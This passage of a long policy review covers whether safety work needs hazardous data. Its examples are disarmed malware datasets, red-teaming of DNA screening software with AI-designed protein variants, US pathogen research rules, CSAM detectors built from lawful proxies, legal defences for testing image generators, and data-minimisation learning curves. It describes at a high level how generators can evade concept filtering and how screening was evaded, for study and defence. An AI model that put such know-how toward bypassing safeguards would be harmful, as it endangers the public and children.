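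These weaknesses matter less for comparing two similar models than for deciding whether one model is safe. O'Brien and colleagues could show that filtering had removed knowledge because they asked both models the same questions. A company deciding whether to release a powerful model needs to know whether the model could guide someone through a difficult task, which takes more than knowing the neighbouring facts.

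### Malware that cannot run

Computer security researchers can often use real malware that will not run. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) published data on nearly 20 million Windows files and about 10 million malware samples they had "disarmed" by changing two fields in each file's header. According to *EMBER2024* (2025), this was the first large labelled dataset to include disarmed malware.

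Disarmed malware is nearly as useful as live malware for training a detector that only reads files, because almost all of the original file is still there. But the developer has to hide the two altered fields from the detector. Otherwise it could learn to identify malware by the zeros in those fields and miss every live sample.

The loss is greater for a detector that watches what programs do, since a disarmed program does nothing. Someone has to run live malware on an isolated computer and record its behaviour. *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (2023) lists two collections of such recordings, one with about 66,000 samples and the other with about 7,000. Once a laboratory has made the recordings, other developers can train on them without handling the malware, so few people need live samples.

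Disarming malware protects against accidents better than against attackers, who can find live samples elsewhere. VirusShare, a public collection, had more than 41 million files when *EMBER2024* came out. Withholding samples has the same weakness. One research team published only the hashes of its samples, short codes that identify each file. *RS-Del* (2023) reports that later researchers used the hashes to download the original malware from VirusShare.

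Easy access to malware both helps and hurts a necessity argument for publishing live samples. If anyone can already download the samples, publishing them adds little danger, but there is also little need to publish them.

### Testing DNA screening

Test material can itself be hazardous, as it was in a 2025 study of DNA screening. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order use software to compare each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes these tools as meant to rule out risk with high confidence, though in practice they cover only known sequences and close variants. AI protein-design tools can propose a version of a protein that has a different sequence but may still work the same way.

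*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested screening software in a way that resembled the automated testing of a chatbot. AI tools wrote variants of proteins of concern, the software screened them, and computer predictions of each protein's structure indicated which variants might still work. Thousands of variants got through, and the team then helped to patch the software. The patched software flagged 97% of the AI-written variants, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

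A later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched tools on short pieces of such variants. Two of the tools reliably detected pieces of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and upgrades improved the other two.

The 2025 exercise took place on computers and required no dangerous substances, but it did require the sequences of dangerous proteins, and it produced a collection of designs that screening had missed. The team therefore released its data in tiers, with an outside organisation vetting requests for the more sensitive parts. A company repairing its screening software may need the designs that the software missed, but most other readers need only the method and the error rates.

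Harmless proteins could have replaced some of this material. A tester could have added a few to the software's list of concerns and checked whether it caught AI-written variants of them. That might have revealed the weakness without producing a list of dangerous designs. But it would have been a worse test of whether the patch worked on dangerous proteins, because a tool may work well on one family of proteins and badly on another.

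### The US necessity test and what replaced it

The US condition that Evans criticised for excluding almost nothing was one of eight in the *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), issued by the US health department, HHS. HHS used this framework, known as P3CO, for research likely to create or use enhanced versions of pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Reviewers had to recommend against any project that failed even one condition.

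Another of the eight required the benefits to justify the risks, so the framework treated necessity and balance as separate tests, as the CJEU does. Reviewers could also approve a project on condition that the researchers changed certain experiments. The CJEU reasoned similarly when it wanted the Romanian residents to consider filming only at night.

In May 2024, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) kept the condition on alternatives almost word for word, changing "question" to "research question". Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) found that biosafety practitioners criticised the policy as unclear in scope and limited to federally funded work. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order overtook it. Institutions had already planned for the 2024 rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related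 to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that only one agency had issued a notice about the order by 9 May.

The July 2026 policy dropped that condition. The US Government now lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. It bans federal funding for work that seeks one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. The ban applies even if a researcher proves that nothing safer would answer the question.

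If an outcome is merely possible, an independent body reviews the project. The researchers must submit a plan to keep their work from becoming the banned kind. A necessity test remains mainly in a fast-track procedure, which officials can request for research prompted by a declared emergency if it is "necessary to facilitate an effective response measure". Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. Funding for borderline work remains suspended until the guidance is out and the review system is running.

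In its official summary of the new rules on risky pathogen research, the US Government promises "a single, clear standard". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the rules. Other experts object to the ban itself, warning in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

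### How the wording compares with data protection law

The older US condition for protecting the public from dangerous pathogens closely resembles the CJEU's necessity test, even though the CJEU's test protects people's data.

| Rule | What would rule the project out | What an alternative must achieve | Who assesses it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2017 | A feasible method that works equally well at less risk | An answer to the same question | The funding agency, then a health department review group |
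| US policy, 2024 | The same | An answer to the same research question | The researcher and institution, then government reviewers |
| US policy, 2026 | A finding that the work is of the banned kind | Alternatives are irrelevant | The researcher and institution, then the funding agency and sometimes an independent body |
| CJEU test for legitimate interest | Less intrusive means that can reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively | The company's legitimate interest | The company itself |

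"Feasible" and the CJEU's "reasonably" both exclude alternatives that are possible only in theory, and "equally efficacious" and "just as effectively" are hard to tell apart. The tests differ mainly in what the alternative has to achieve. There is more room to ask whether other data would do when the goal is an interest such as network security than when it is a specific research question. Evans's proposal to look at the wider goal would therefore have brought the US rule closer to European practice.

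The 2026 policy is more like the ban in Article 9 GDPR. Under both, a researcher must stop if no exception applies, however good the reason for the work. Such a ban is easier to defend for pathogens than for data, because the people at risk from an escaped virus cannot opt out. But it can also stop an experiment that is the only way to learn something useful.

### Grading the data by risk

For most purely computational work, the 2026 policy relies on an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with an outright ban. Bloomfield and colleagues want controls on the data used to train biological models, with different controls for each of five tiers.

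The lowest restricted tier would include genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals and plants, and would have access logs and download limits. Users of more hazardous data would have to prove who they are and then get approval for a particular use. For the highest tier, they would first have to pass a screening. In the top two tiers, researchers would send their code to a secure environment and take out only results that someone had checked. The controls would apply only to newly created data.

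More than 100 researchers endorsed the appeal behind the proposal, according to *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that the concern was not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The main targets are specialised models that learn from biological data.

The proposal borrows data minimisation from privacy law but not the necessity test, since nobody would have to show that a safer dataset could not serve the same aim. Reviewers could easily ask about this before approving a use.

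The tiers also rest on Bloomfield and colleagues' expectation that the most dangerous abilities will depend on laboratory measurements of what a virus does, which are scarce and therefore controllable. That expectation may be wrong, since they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If sequences turn out to be enough, restricting the measurements will achieve much less, and the tiers will need redrawing.

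Delay is another objection. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the system would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which addresses much of this concern. But someone has to decide that an outbreak is significant, and the data are most useful before everyone agrees that it is. Bloomfield and colleagues also want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, because scientists have waited months for access to human genetic data under existing US rules.

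### Checking that a proxy predicts real danger

A proxy for a danger is useful only if it tracks that danger. In the DNA study, the proxy was a computer's prediction about a protein. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some AI-designed proteins of this kind.

Suppose a screening tool misses 30 of 1,000 variants. That is 30 dangerous misses if every variant works, and about three if only one in ten does. A tester comparing two tools might reach the same verdict either way, but a government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which figure is right.

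Making the toxins would answer the question directly, but it would be the most dangerous way to do so. A laboratory could instead start with harmless proteins whose activity is easy to measure, make AI-written variants of them, and check whether the computer correctly predicted which ones would still work. If the predictions failed for harmless proteins, there would be little reason to trust them for toxins. If they held up across many protein families, a few tightly controlled toxin experiments might settle the remaining doubt, or might not be needed.

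Chatbots raise the same problem, since a high score on WMDP does not prove that a model could help a beginner in a laboratory. A developer could give novices a harmless task of similar difficulty and see whether those using the model did better. The task would leave out anything specific to weapons, but unlike a multiple-choice test, it would measure practical help.

The 2026 US policy may complicate experiments on redesigned toxins. It covers toxins as well as microbes and applies as soon as a federally funded researcher plans to make something designed on a computer. One of the seven listed outcomes is helping an agent to evade "detection methodologies". The phrase probably refers to medical and environmental tests, but a reviewer could read it to include DNA screening. On that reading, a laboratory checking whether a redesigned toxin still worked might fall under the ban if the consequences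 could also be serious enough. Under the 2017 wording, the laboratory could at least have argued that experiments with harmless proteins had left a question unanswered.

### Who should hold the dangerous tests

The need for dangerous test material also depends on who else has it. Under a US policy issued on 5 November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify screening software and try to defeat it in tests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomes these tests as a replacement for a patchwork in which companies vouched for themselves (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

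Once NIST has a good collection, a software company will find it harder to justify building its own. The company could develop its product on variants of harmless proteins and send it to NIST for the final check. NIST would have to keep part of the collection secret and change it regularly, or companies would tune their software to pass.

The policy binds only people and organisations that receive federal life sciences money, and NIST's duties depend on funding. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier and to have NIST also test the software against AI-designed sequences.

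No collection can include a danger that nobody has thought of. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which new proteins will be dangerous is a significant future challenge. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for screening by function, so that software would assess what a protein does even if it resembles nothing on a list of known dangers. Such software would have to learn to recognize harmful functions, so its developers would have one of the better claims to the laboratory data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

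Their secure environments suit that work only partly. A developer could train a model on hazardous data there, but could not take out the raw parameters if the data were of the most hazardous kind. DNA suppliers therefore could not install a screener trained on such data on their own machines. They would have to send their customers' orders, which are often commercially confidential, to the screener. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes automated screening that keeps orders private, and suppliers would probably not use a screener trained on restricted data without similar protection.

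## Can child sexual abuse material be detected without training on it?

A detector for child sexual abuse images would learn something from real ones. But in most countries a company would commit an offence by possessing them, so it rarely gets to argue that it needs them.

Companies need to find abuse images among the files people upload and to make sure that their own image generators cannot produce new ones. They can do much of the detection with lawful data. Checking the generators is harder, because the most direct test is to ask for an abuse image, and a tester who got one would usually have broken the law.

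### Matching known images

Detection usually starts with a search for copies of already identified images. Software compares each file's hash, a short identifying code, with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that AI companies can get these hashes from hotlines, the organisations that receive reports of abuse images, without holding the images themselves.

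Matching is quick and intrudes very little. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds to check a traveller's phone against millions of files in the UK police database. The officer gets an alert but does not see the image. However, the scan cannot find an image that isn't already in the database, and everything an image generator makes is new. The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase it reported implies about 13 the year before.

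Ordinary hashes also fail if someone changes the file slightly. Perceptual hashes, which match pictures that look alike, cope better, but *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which altered images still escaped detection by Apple's NeuralHash, a perceptual hash. In the research it cites, attackers also recovered some details of a picture from its hash, so a list of hashes needs protection too.

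*Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) describes another method, a classifier that reads only file paths (the names of files and folders) and not the images. On hard drives it had not seen, it found more than 90% of the abuse files, and more than 90% of the files it flagged were abuse material. This could help police search a seized computer, but it would be little use on a platform where uploads have random names.

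### Detectors built from lawful pictures

To find new images, researchers usually break the problem into parts they can study lawfully, which Coelho and colleagues call proxy tasks. The most common are recognising nudity, which a model can learn from adult pornography, and estimating age, which it can learn from ordinary photographs. A simple detector flags a picture if it appears to show both nudity and a child.

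Brazil's Federal Police have made it possible to test such systems on real material. In 2018, Macedo and colleagues worked with them to create RCPD, a collection of 2,138 images, including 836 of abuse, 286 of adult pornography, and harmless pictures with and without people. The police keep the collection and run the researchers' tests. Macedo and colleagues' detector combined an existing pornography filter with a model that estimated age from faces. It detected 64.6% of the abuse images, compared with 41.2% for NuDetective, an older tool that looks for nudity. Gangwar and colleagues reported 92.7% accuracy in 2021, but they used their own closed dataset, so their result is not comparable.

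The newest of these systems, described in *Classifying by Proxy* (Ernesto, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), combines seven existing models that assess nudity, age and perceived gender, skin tone, body position, objects and the type of place shown. A small final model then uses their results to classify whether the picture shows abuse.

The table compares the results that Ernesto and colleagues report on RCPD. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of abuse images flagged and the share of other images not flagged.

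| Detector | Use of real abuse images | Accuracy | Abuse images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuDetective | None | 57.4% | 41.2% |
| Macedo and colleagues, 2018 | None | 79.8% | 64.6% |
| Coelho and colleagues, 2025 | Five at a time as examples, with no training on them | 65.4% | 91.0% |
| General image model plus a final model | Final model trained on them | 87.0% (balanced) | 85.5% |
| Ernesto and colleagues, 2026 | Final model trained on them | 90.0% (balanced) | 87.5% |

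Coelho and colleagues' detector mainly recognises types of room. It caught the most abuse images but also flagged roughly 60% of the other images, so it would be more useful for deciding which images an officer should look at first than for blocking uploads.

Ernesto and colleagues' headline figure of 91.9% comes from the images they used to choose the best combination of models. On images they set aside for a final test, balanced accuracy was 87.0%. The system caught 84% of the abuse images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

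That error rate would be workable for an officer sorting through a seized hard drive, but not for a large platform. If a million uploads included 100 abuse images, the system would find 84 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, since family photographs are easier to judge than the adult pornography in the police collection. Even so, each one could put someone under suspicion of a very serious crime.

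The mix of images in RCPD also inflates the results. The nudity model, combined only with a final model, scored 90.5%, while the age model scored 52.1%, barely better than guessing. Nudity is a strong clue in a collection with nearly three times as many abuse images as adult pornographic ones. On most platforms that allow pornography, the proportions would be very different, and a detector that relied on nudity would mostly flag images of adults.

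RCPD also counts a picture as abuse only if it shows a child of 13 or under, although the most widely accepted definition of a child goes up to 18. The results are therefore little help in judging performance on images of older teenagers, whom a model can more easily mistake for adults. The officer who reviewed the system also noticed that the nudity model treated young girls in swimwear as more similar to adult pornography than boys in swimwear.

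### What do real images add?

Ernesto and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than it first appears that lawful data is enough, because they trained the final model on the numbers that the seven other models produced from real abuse images. When they replaced the seven models with one general image model that had no special training in age or nudity, the system scored 86.1% on the final test, less than a point lower. Much of the improvement since 2018 may therefore come from training the final model on data from real abuse images, though the underlying models have also improved.

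A fair comparison would require training the same final model twice, once on real abuse images and once on lawful pictures only. Ernesto and colleagues suggest building a version without abuse images in future. They also warn that if anyone could download such a detector, offenders could use it to search for abuse images.

Training a whole detector on real abuse images does not guarantee a better result. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), from the Polish research institute NASK, describes training on an isolated server where the researchers could not see the data. Their best model recognised sexually explicit content with 90.17% accuracy, after they added adult pornography and harmless pictures to the training set. The task and data differ from those in Brazil, so the figures do not show which approach is better, but they suggest that lawful pictures are useful even to a team that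 can train on real abuse images.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that detectors trained on real material catch images that proxy methods miss, such as those where the child's face is hidden or there is no explicit nudity. This is plausible, because the age model in the Brazilian system needs a face and about 10% of the pictures in RCPD do not show one. Other clues can partly make up for a missing face. The officer found that abuse images without clear faces formed a distinct group, which the final model could learn to recognise, but only because its training included real examples.

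On this evidence, a good detector probably needs some real abuse images, though perhaps only hundreds, and only for the last stage of training. That stage can take place on police premises, which would leave a company little reason to hold the images itself. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for the most dangerous biological data, with researchers sending their code to the data. In *Seeing without Looking*, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) go further and argue that abuse images should always stay solely with law enforcement. Their method describes a collection to researchers, including the objects and lighting in its images, without letting them see it.

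Police might also have to keep the finished detector, because an attacker can sometimes recover information about training images from a model. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that tried to extract 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images from image generators and recovered only 109 near copies. A detector that returns only a score should reveal less, but even a small risk matters when the training images show abuse. The Brazilian design limits the risk, since the police can keep the small final model and let anyone use the other seven.

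Testing a detector also requires real abuse images. *Computer vision-based CSAM screening* describes a tool whose developers had no such images, so they could measure its speed and false alarms but not how many abuse images it missed. A company can avoid this problem by sending its detector to the police or a hotline and getting back only the error rates.

Lawful substitutes do not always respect children's rights either. A model that estimates age must be trained on photographs of real children, and Coelho and colleagues point out that UNICEF strongly advises against collecting these online without proper consent. A company could instead pay for posed photographs with the agreement of the children and their parents. It would get fewer pictures, but it could better answer the charge that it protects some children by ignoring the privacy of others.

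### Can a company test its image generator lawfully?

Developers can reduce the risk by using hashes and detectors to remove abuse images from a generator's training data. This doesn't eliminate the risk, because a generator can also combine things it learned separately, such as the appearance of children and adult pornography.

In a harmless example, Kale and colleagues trained image generators on some pictures of people with blonde hair and others of people wearing glasses, but none showing both. The generators could still produce blonde people in glasses. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for an abuse image. Kale and colleagues report that generators could still make pictures of children in glasses after Cretu and Kireev's team had removed 94% of the images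 of children from the training data.

A developer therefore cannot assume that a generator is safe just because its training data contained no abuse. Removing nearly all pictures of children or nearly all adult material from the training data would be more reliable. Removing the adult material seems much easier for a company whose product does not need to make pornography.

Stand-ins such as glasses can reveal a general weakness, but Mai and colleagues say that nobody knows how well the results carry over to abuse images. A generator may represent the real subject differently from the stand-in, and offenders may adapt the generator in ways the harmless tests do not imitate. Mai and colleagues want authorised organisations to repeat some of these tests on real material to find out which stand-ins work.

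Other tests avoid making a finished picture. One method feeds random noise through an image generator and examines its internal activity for signs that someone has adapted it to make abuse images. So far the method works on LoRAs, small add-on files that specialise a generator, and it would need further work to resist deliberate evasion. A company also cannot use it to find out whether a determined user could get an abuse image out of a general-purpose generator.

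Another possibility is to stop the generator early. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so a program could look for warning signs before the picture is complete. Kale and colleagues recommend more research on this. But official guidance in the US and the UK treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, so a half-finished picture might still be illegal.

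A company can also disconnect the generator and check only whether its refusal classifier blocks forbidden requests. This should avoid making any images and would find many faults. But it would not show what the generator does with a request that gets through, or with an innocent-looking request that produces something illegal.

### The UK's technology testing defence

British ministers concluded that these indirect methods were not enough. Hanson told Parliament that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether an AI system could make abuse images, or took a serious legal risk if they tried. The companies therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

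Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, create a defence for people authorised to test technology. Authorised testers may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a system to produce illegal material, or test whether it could be used that way. The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, so an AI company, a charity or a university could qualify. The minister can set conditions, charge fees, suspend or withdraw permission, and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

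The defence can cover a long list of offences, including making or possessing indecent images of children. Hanson extended the original plan to advice on grooming, so the defence could apply to tests of chatbots as well as image generators. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister can change the list as the law develops, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland wanted the defence to apply there too.

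Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives the minister power to make regulations. Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in November 2026 that the defence was "not yet operational". A company that tested its generator relying on section 111 alone would still risk prosecution.

The Act also contains no necessity test for these authorisations, so an applicant does not have to show that harmless stand-ins or refusal tests would be inadequate. The minister could add this as a condition, and probably should, since it would limit direct testing to questions that safer methods cannot answer.

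The defence also does not clearly help a company that wants to train a detector on real images. It covers activities connected with testing whether technology can create illegal material. A company might argue that it needed a detector to score those tests, but building one to scan customers' uploads would serve a different purpose.

The Act's offence covering abuse-image generators has a separate defence for people who act to prevent or detect crime, which may eventually help some testers. But the offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Anyone relying on the defence would also have to prove it in a criminal trial, so few companies would choose to run a safety programme on that basis.

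Some members of the House of Lords wanted to require companies to assess risk, not just permit them to test. Baroness Kidron's amendment to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* would have required online services to assess the risk that people could use them to make abuse images, and to report any risk to the regulator Ofcom. The enacted section on image generators contains no such duty.

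### The position in the United States

US law gives companies no comparable way to test. Federal law bans AI-generated abuse images that show an identifiable child, are indistinguishable from images of a real child, or are obscene. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects wholly artificial images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Congress responded with a narrower ban in 2003.

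This leaves some room for argument, but not enough for a safety team to rely on. Obscenity depends partly on local standards and on whether the work has serious scientific or other value. Someone testing a generator cannot know in advance what it will produce, or whether a court would accept that a test image had scientific value. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test harmless stand-ins or avoid the subject.

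The table shows what different organisations may generally do under US law, according to Kale and colleagues.

| | AI companies | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use hashes of known images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hold abuse images | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Train detectors on them | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate them to test a model | No | No | Yes |

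One legal exception may let a company train a detector on numerical features extracted from abuse images it finds on its own platform. Hotlines can also give other organisations secure, limited access to images for building detectors. So a US company may be able to train a detector on real material, but it cannot lawfully test its generator directly. The police can run such tests, but Kale and colleagues warn that police forces may lack the money or technical skill.

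Kale and colleagues want policymakers to let vetted institutions run limited tests in secure conditions. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had already proposed a wider legal "safe harbor" for AI testing. Mai and colleagues found no federal or state testing exemption in force.

Some states have added offences for people who make abuse tools. Texas bans AI systems whose sole intended purpose is to produce CSAM, and Tennessee bans tools designed for it. Minnesota bans services based on what they let users do, which in this case is create fake nude pictures of identifiable people. A company can comply with the Texas law by not intending its system to produce CSAM, but to comply with Minnesota's it needs to know what its service can do.

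### The EU's ban on unsafe generators

The EU has gone further by making safeguards part of the test for whether a company may sell a generator at all. Article 5(1)(bb) of the AI Act, which applies from December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if two things are true:

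- The system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that the company observes or that others report.

A general-purpose image generator could easily meet the first condition, because it may be able to combine concepts of children and nudity. Its developer would then depend on having good safeguards. The obvious way to show that these safeguards reliably prevent abuse images would be to try hard to produce some, which the developer may not be allowed to do.

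The EU ban makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have lawful authority for what they do. The exception does not create that authority, so a developer may be able to test in one member state but not in another. The ban on using a system also applies when someone uses it "for the purpose of generating" abuse material. A tester asks for such material while hoping the system won't produce it, and without a national defence a court could decide that this counts as using the system for that purpose. Article 4a, which permits some use of sensitive data to correct bias, does not help with such tests.

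The wording "reasonable and adequate" gives developers some protection because it does not require proof by direct testing. A company could show that it had cleaned its training data, blocked forbidden requests, run substitute tests and responded quickly to reports. It would be unfair for a regulator to expect tests that the law forbids. But if the substitute tests were misleading, offenders would discover this before anyone else.

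The UK has a similar problem with fake intimate images of adults. Since June 2026, it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating them, unless the supplier proves that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from making them without consent. A company can test these safeguards with photographs of consenting adults, but children cannot consent, so direct tests for CSAM need permission from the state.

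### What is at stake for victims

Hash matching directly helps the child in an image by finding other copies for removal. Training a detector uses a record of one child's abuse mainly to protect others. Some survivors may want their images to help in this way, while others may feel that every further use repeats the harm. Kale and colleagues recommend that AI companies ask survivors about partly cleaned training data and the risk of harming them again. Police and hotlines could also consult survivors before approving a training project.

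Testing a generator raises a different concern because it can create new abuse images. Mai and colleagues consider generating such an image in itself a further harm to victims. The generator might also reproduce a real child's face, even if the tester did not ask for one. People who have to look at the results may suffer lasting psychological harm.

The case for authorised testing is that someone will eventually try to get abuse images out of any popular generator. A tester can report a weakness before release and destroy the resulting images, which an offender would keep or share. A good safeguard also limits the images that testing creates, because it blocks the attempts. If the safeguard fails, the tester can stop after the first reproducible success, which is enough to show that the company must repair it.

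Authorised testers can reduce the harm further by letting software score and delete each image without anyone seeing it, and by never using a real child's name or photograph. They would need more images to measure exactly how often a safeguard fails, but a company deciding whether to release a generator rarely needs that figure.

This argument is weaker for generators that people can download and modify. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-made abuse images come from these generators, and that offenders adapt them using existing abuse material. A full test would have to do the same, using real victims' images to build the kind of tool the law is meant to suppress. Researchers should first measure how easily a generator learns a harmless subject that its developers tried to block. If direct tests are still needed, the police or another authorised body that already holds the images should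 carry them out.

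## How can a developer measure how much data is enough?

A developer that says it needs real conversations can test that claim by training the same detector on different amounts of data and measuring how much each addition improves performance. Researchers call this performance-based data minimisation. They tie the purpose of the data to a measurable result, then look for the smallest amount of data that achieves it. Most of their experiments use film ratings or bank records, so a safety team can use their methods but can't rely on their figures for how much data is enough.

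### Defining the minimum

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, studied systems that recommend films and places. They argued that a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague to set a limit, so they replaced it with a score for the quality of the recommendations. Their global definition sets the minimum at the smallest number of ratings per user that keeps the average score within a set tolerance of the score with all the data. Their per-user definition requires each user's score to stay within the tolerance.

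The global definition allowed large cuts. The team took about 2,500 people's film ratings, kept the full records of 70% of them and limited the number of ratings from each of the rest. A limit of 15 ratings withheld 79% of those users' data on average, and one algorithm's typical error rose only from 0.818 to 0.828 stars. With a single rating each, it rose to 0.876. The algorithm still had everyone else's full records, so the result does not show that a developer could build the system with so little data from every user.

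The per-user definition allowed much less, because small average losses hid large ones for some people. Biega and colleagues checked whether six characteristics, such as how many films a person had rated, could predict who lost. For one of their two algorithms, these explained at most about a tenth of the variation. They suggest that the people a system already serves badly lose most, but in their reported results, users who started with more accurate recommendations tended to lose more. A developer cannot easily guess the losses of particular groups, so it has to measure them.

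Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose a method for deciding when a company should stop collecting data. The company gathers data in batches, estimates after each batch how much the next would help, and stops when the expected gain per item falls below a threshold chosen beforehand. They describe three phases: the system performs badly with very little data, then improves steadily, and finally barely changes as more data is added. They consider collection in the last phase hard to justify as necessary. About 20% of users got worse recommendations as the system collected more data, and a company that tracked only average performance would miss this.

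Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, started from a complete dataset and removed individual entries, such as one customer's age. They looked for the smallest set of entries that satisfies

loss(model trained on the reduced data) − loss(model trained on all the data) ≤ α

where loss measures how wrong a model is on the original data, and α is the drop in quality that the developer will accept. On a bank's marketing records, they could keep 18.75% of the data for a 2% drop in accuracy, or 6.25% for a 5% drop.

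Five random removals of three quarters of the bank data left five datasets, no two of which shared more than about 26% of their contents. Many different datasets may therefore be adequate, with no single one necessary. A developer could choose the one that exposes people least, and would struggle to argue that any particular person's record was indispensable.

This method has a legal weakness, because the developer must hold all the data before it can learn which parts it did not need. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in their survey *SoK*, note the same problem in data-selection methods generally. They also found no standard way to evaluate minimisation, and point out that "limited to what is necessary" is hard to apply when much more data makes a model slightly more accurate. Collecting data in batches works better for a developer that must justify each use in advance.

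### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. A common formula is

error(n) = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of training examples, and c is the error that remains however much data the developer adds, for instance because some conversations are ambiguous even to experts. The rest of the error, a·n^(−b), can be reduced with more data. Its size depends on a, and how fast it shrinks depends on b. Doubling the data multiplies this part of the error by 2^(−b).

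Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.05. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 cuts the error from 15% to 6%, but increasing it from 10,000 to a million only cuts the error to 5.1%. The slope of the curve, −a·b·n^(−b−1), gives the change in error from one more example, and a developer can compare that change with the smallest gain it has decided is worth having.

For a detector that starts with synthetic data, n can stand for the number of real conversations added. The formula does not work at n = 0, so the developer should record the result with synthetic data alone as a separate baseline. The developer also needs results at more than three sizes, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three points. It can get these results by retraining the detector on subsets of the conversations it already has.

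Shanmugam and colleagues found this formula too optimistic. In one test on ratings of businesses, collection should have stopped after about 41% of the available data, but it continued to 53% under the formula, which extended the steady improvement of the middle phase into the flat part of the curve. With a separate curve for each phase, collection stopped at about 42%. A developer can use the simple formula to decide whether to try one more small batch, but should not use it to justify a very large, untested collection.

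### How soon do the gains flatten?

Published results vary too widely for a developer to take a sufficient amount of data for one tool and apply it to another. *AEIOU* (2024) describes a detector of unsafe requests to image generators that was already accurate with 10 training examples and barely improved after 500. The moderation system in *Case as Judge* (2026), which looks up similar labelled cases instead of training on them, kept improving as its library grew from 1,000 cases to 40,000. Its average F1 score across categories rose from 64.0% to 83.8%.

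The best evidence on mixing real and synthetic text comes from fact-checking and question answering. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) kept the size of each training set fixed and replaced increasing shares of the human-written examples with synthetic ones. Replacing up to 90% usually did little harm, but replacing the last 10% made performance much worse. In training sets of 5,000 examples, models reliably performed better with 125 human-written examples than with none. Matching the benefit of 200 extra human-written examples usually took at least ten times as many synthetic ones, and on one dataset it took more than 17,000.

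This supports using a little real data, but the human examples came from research datasets, not private chats, so a safety team might get the same benefit from examples supplied by contractors. Even a little real data is not always necessary. In *Real-Fake* (2023), a small image classifier trained only on synthetic pictures beat one trained on real photographs once it had 2.5 times as many pictures. In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024), training on synthetic images plus 5% of the real ones worked about as well as training on all the real ones.

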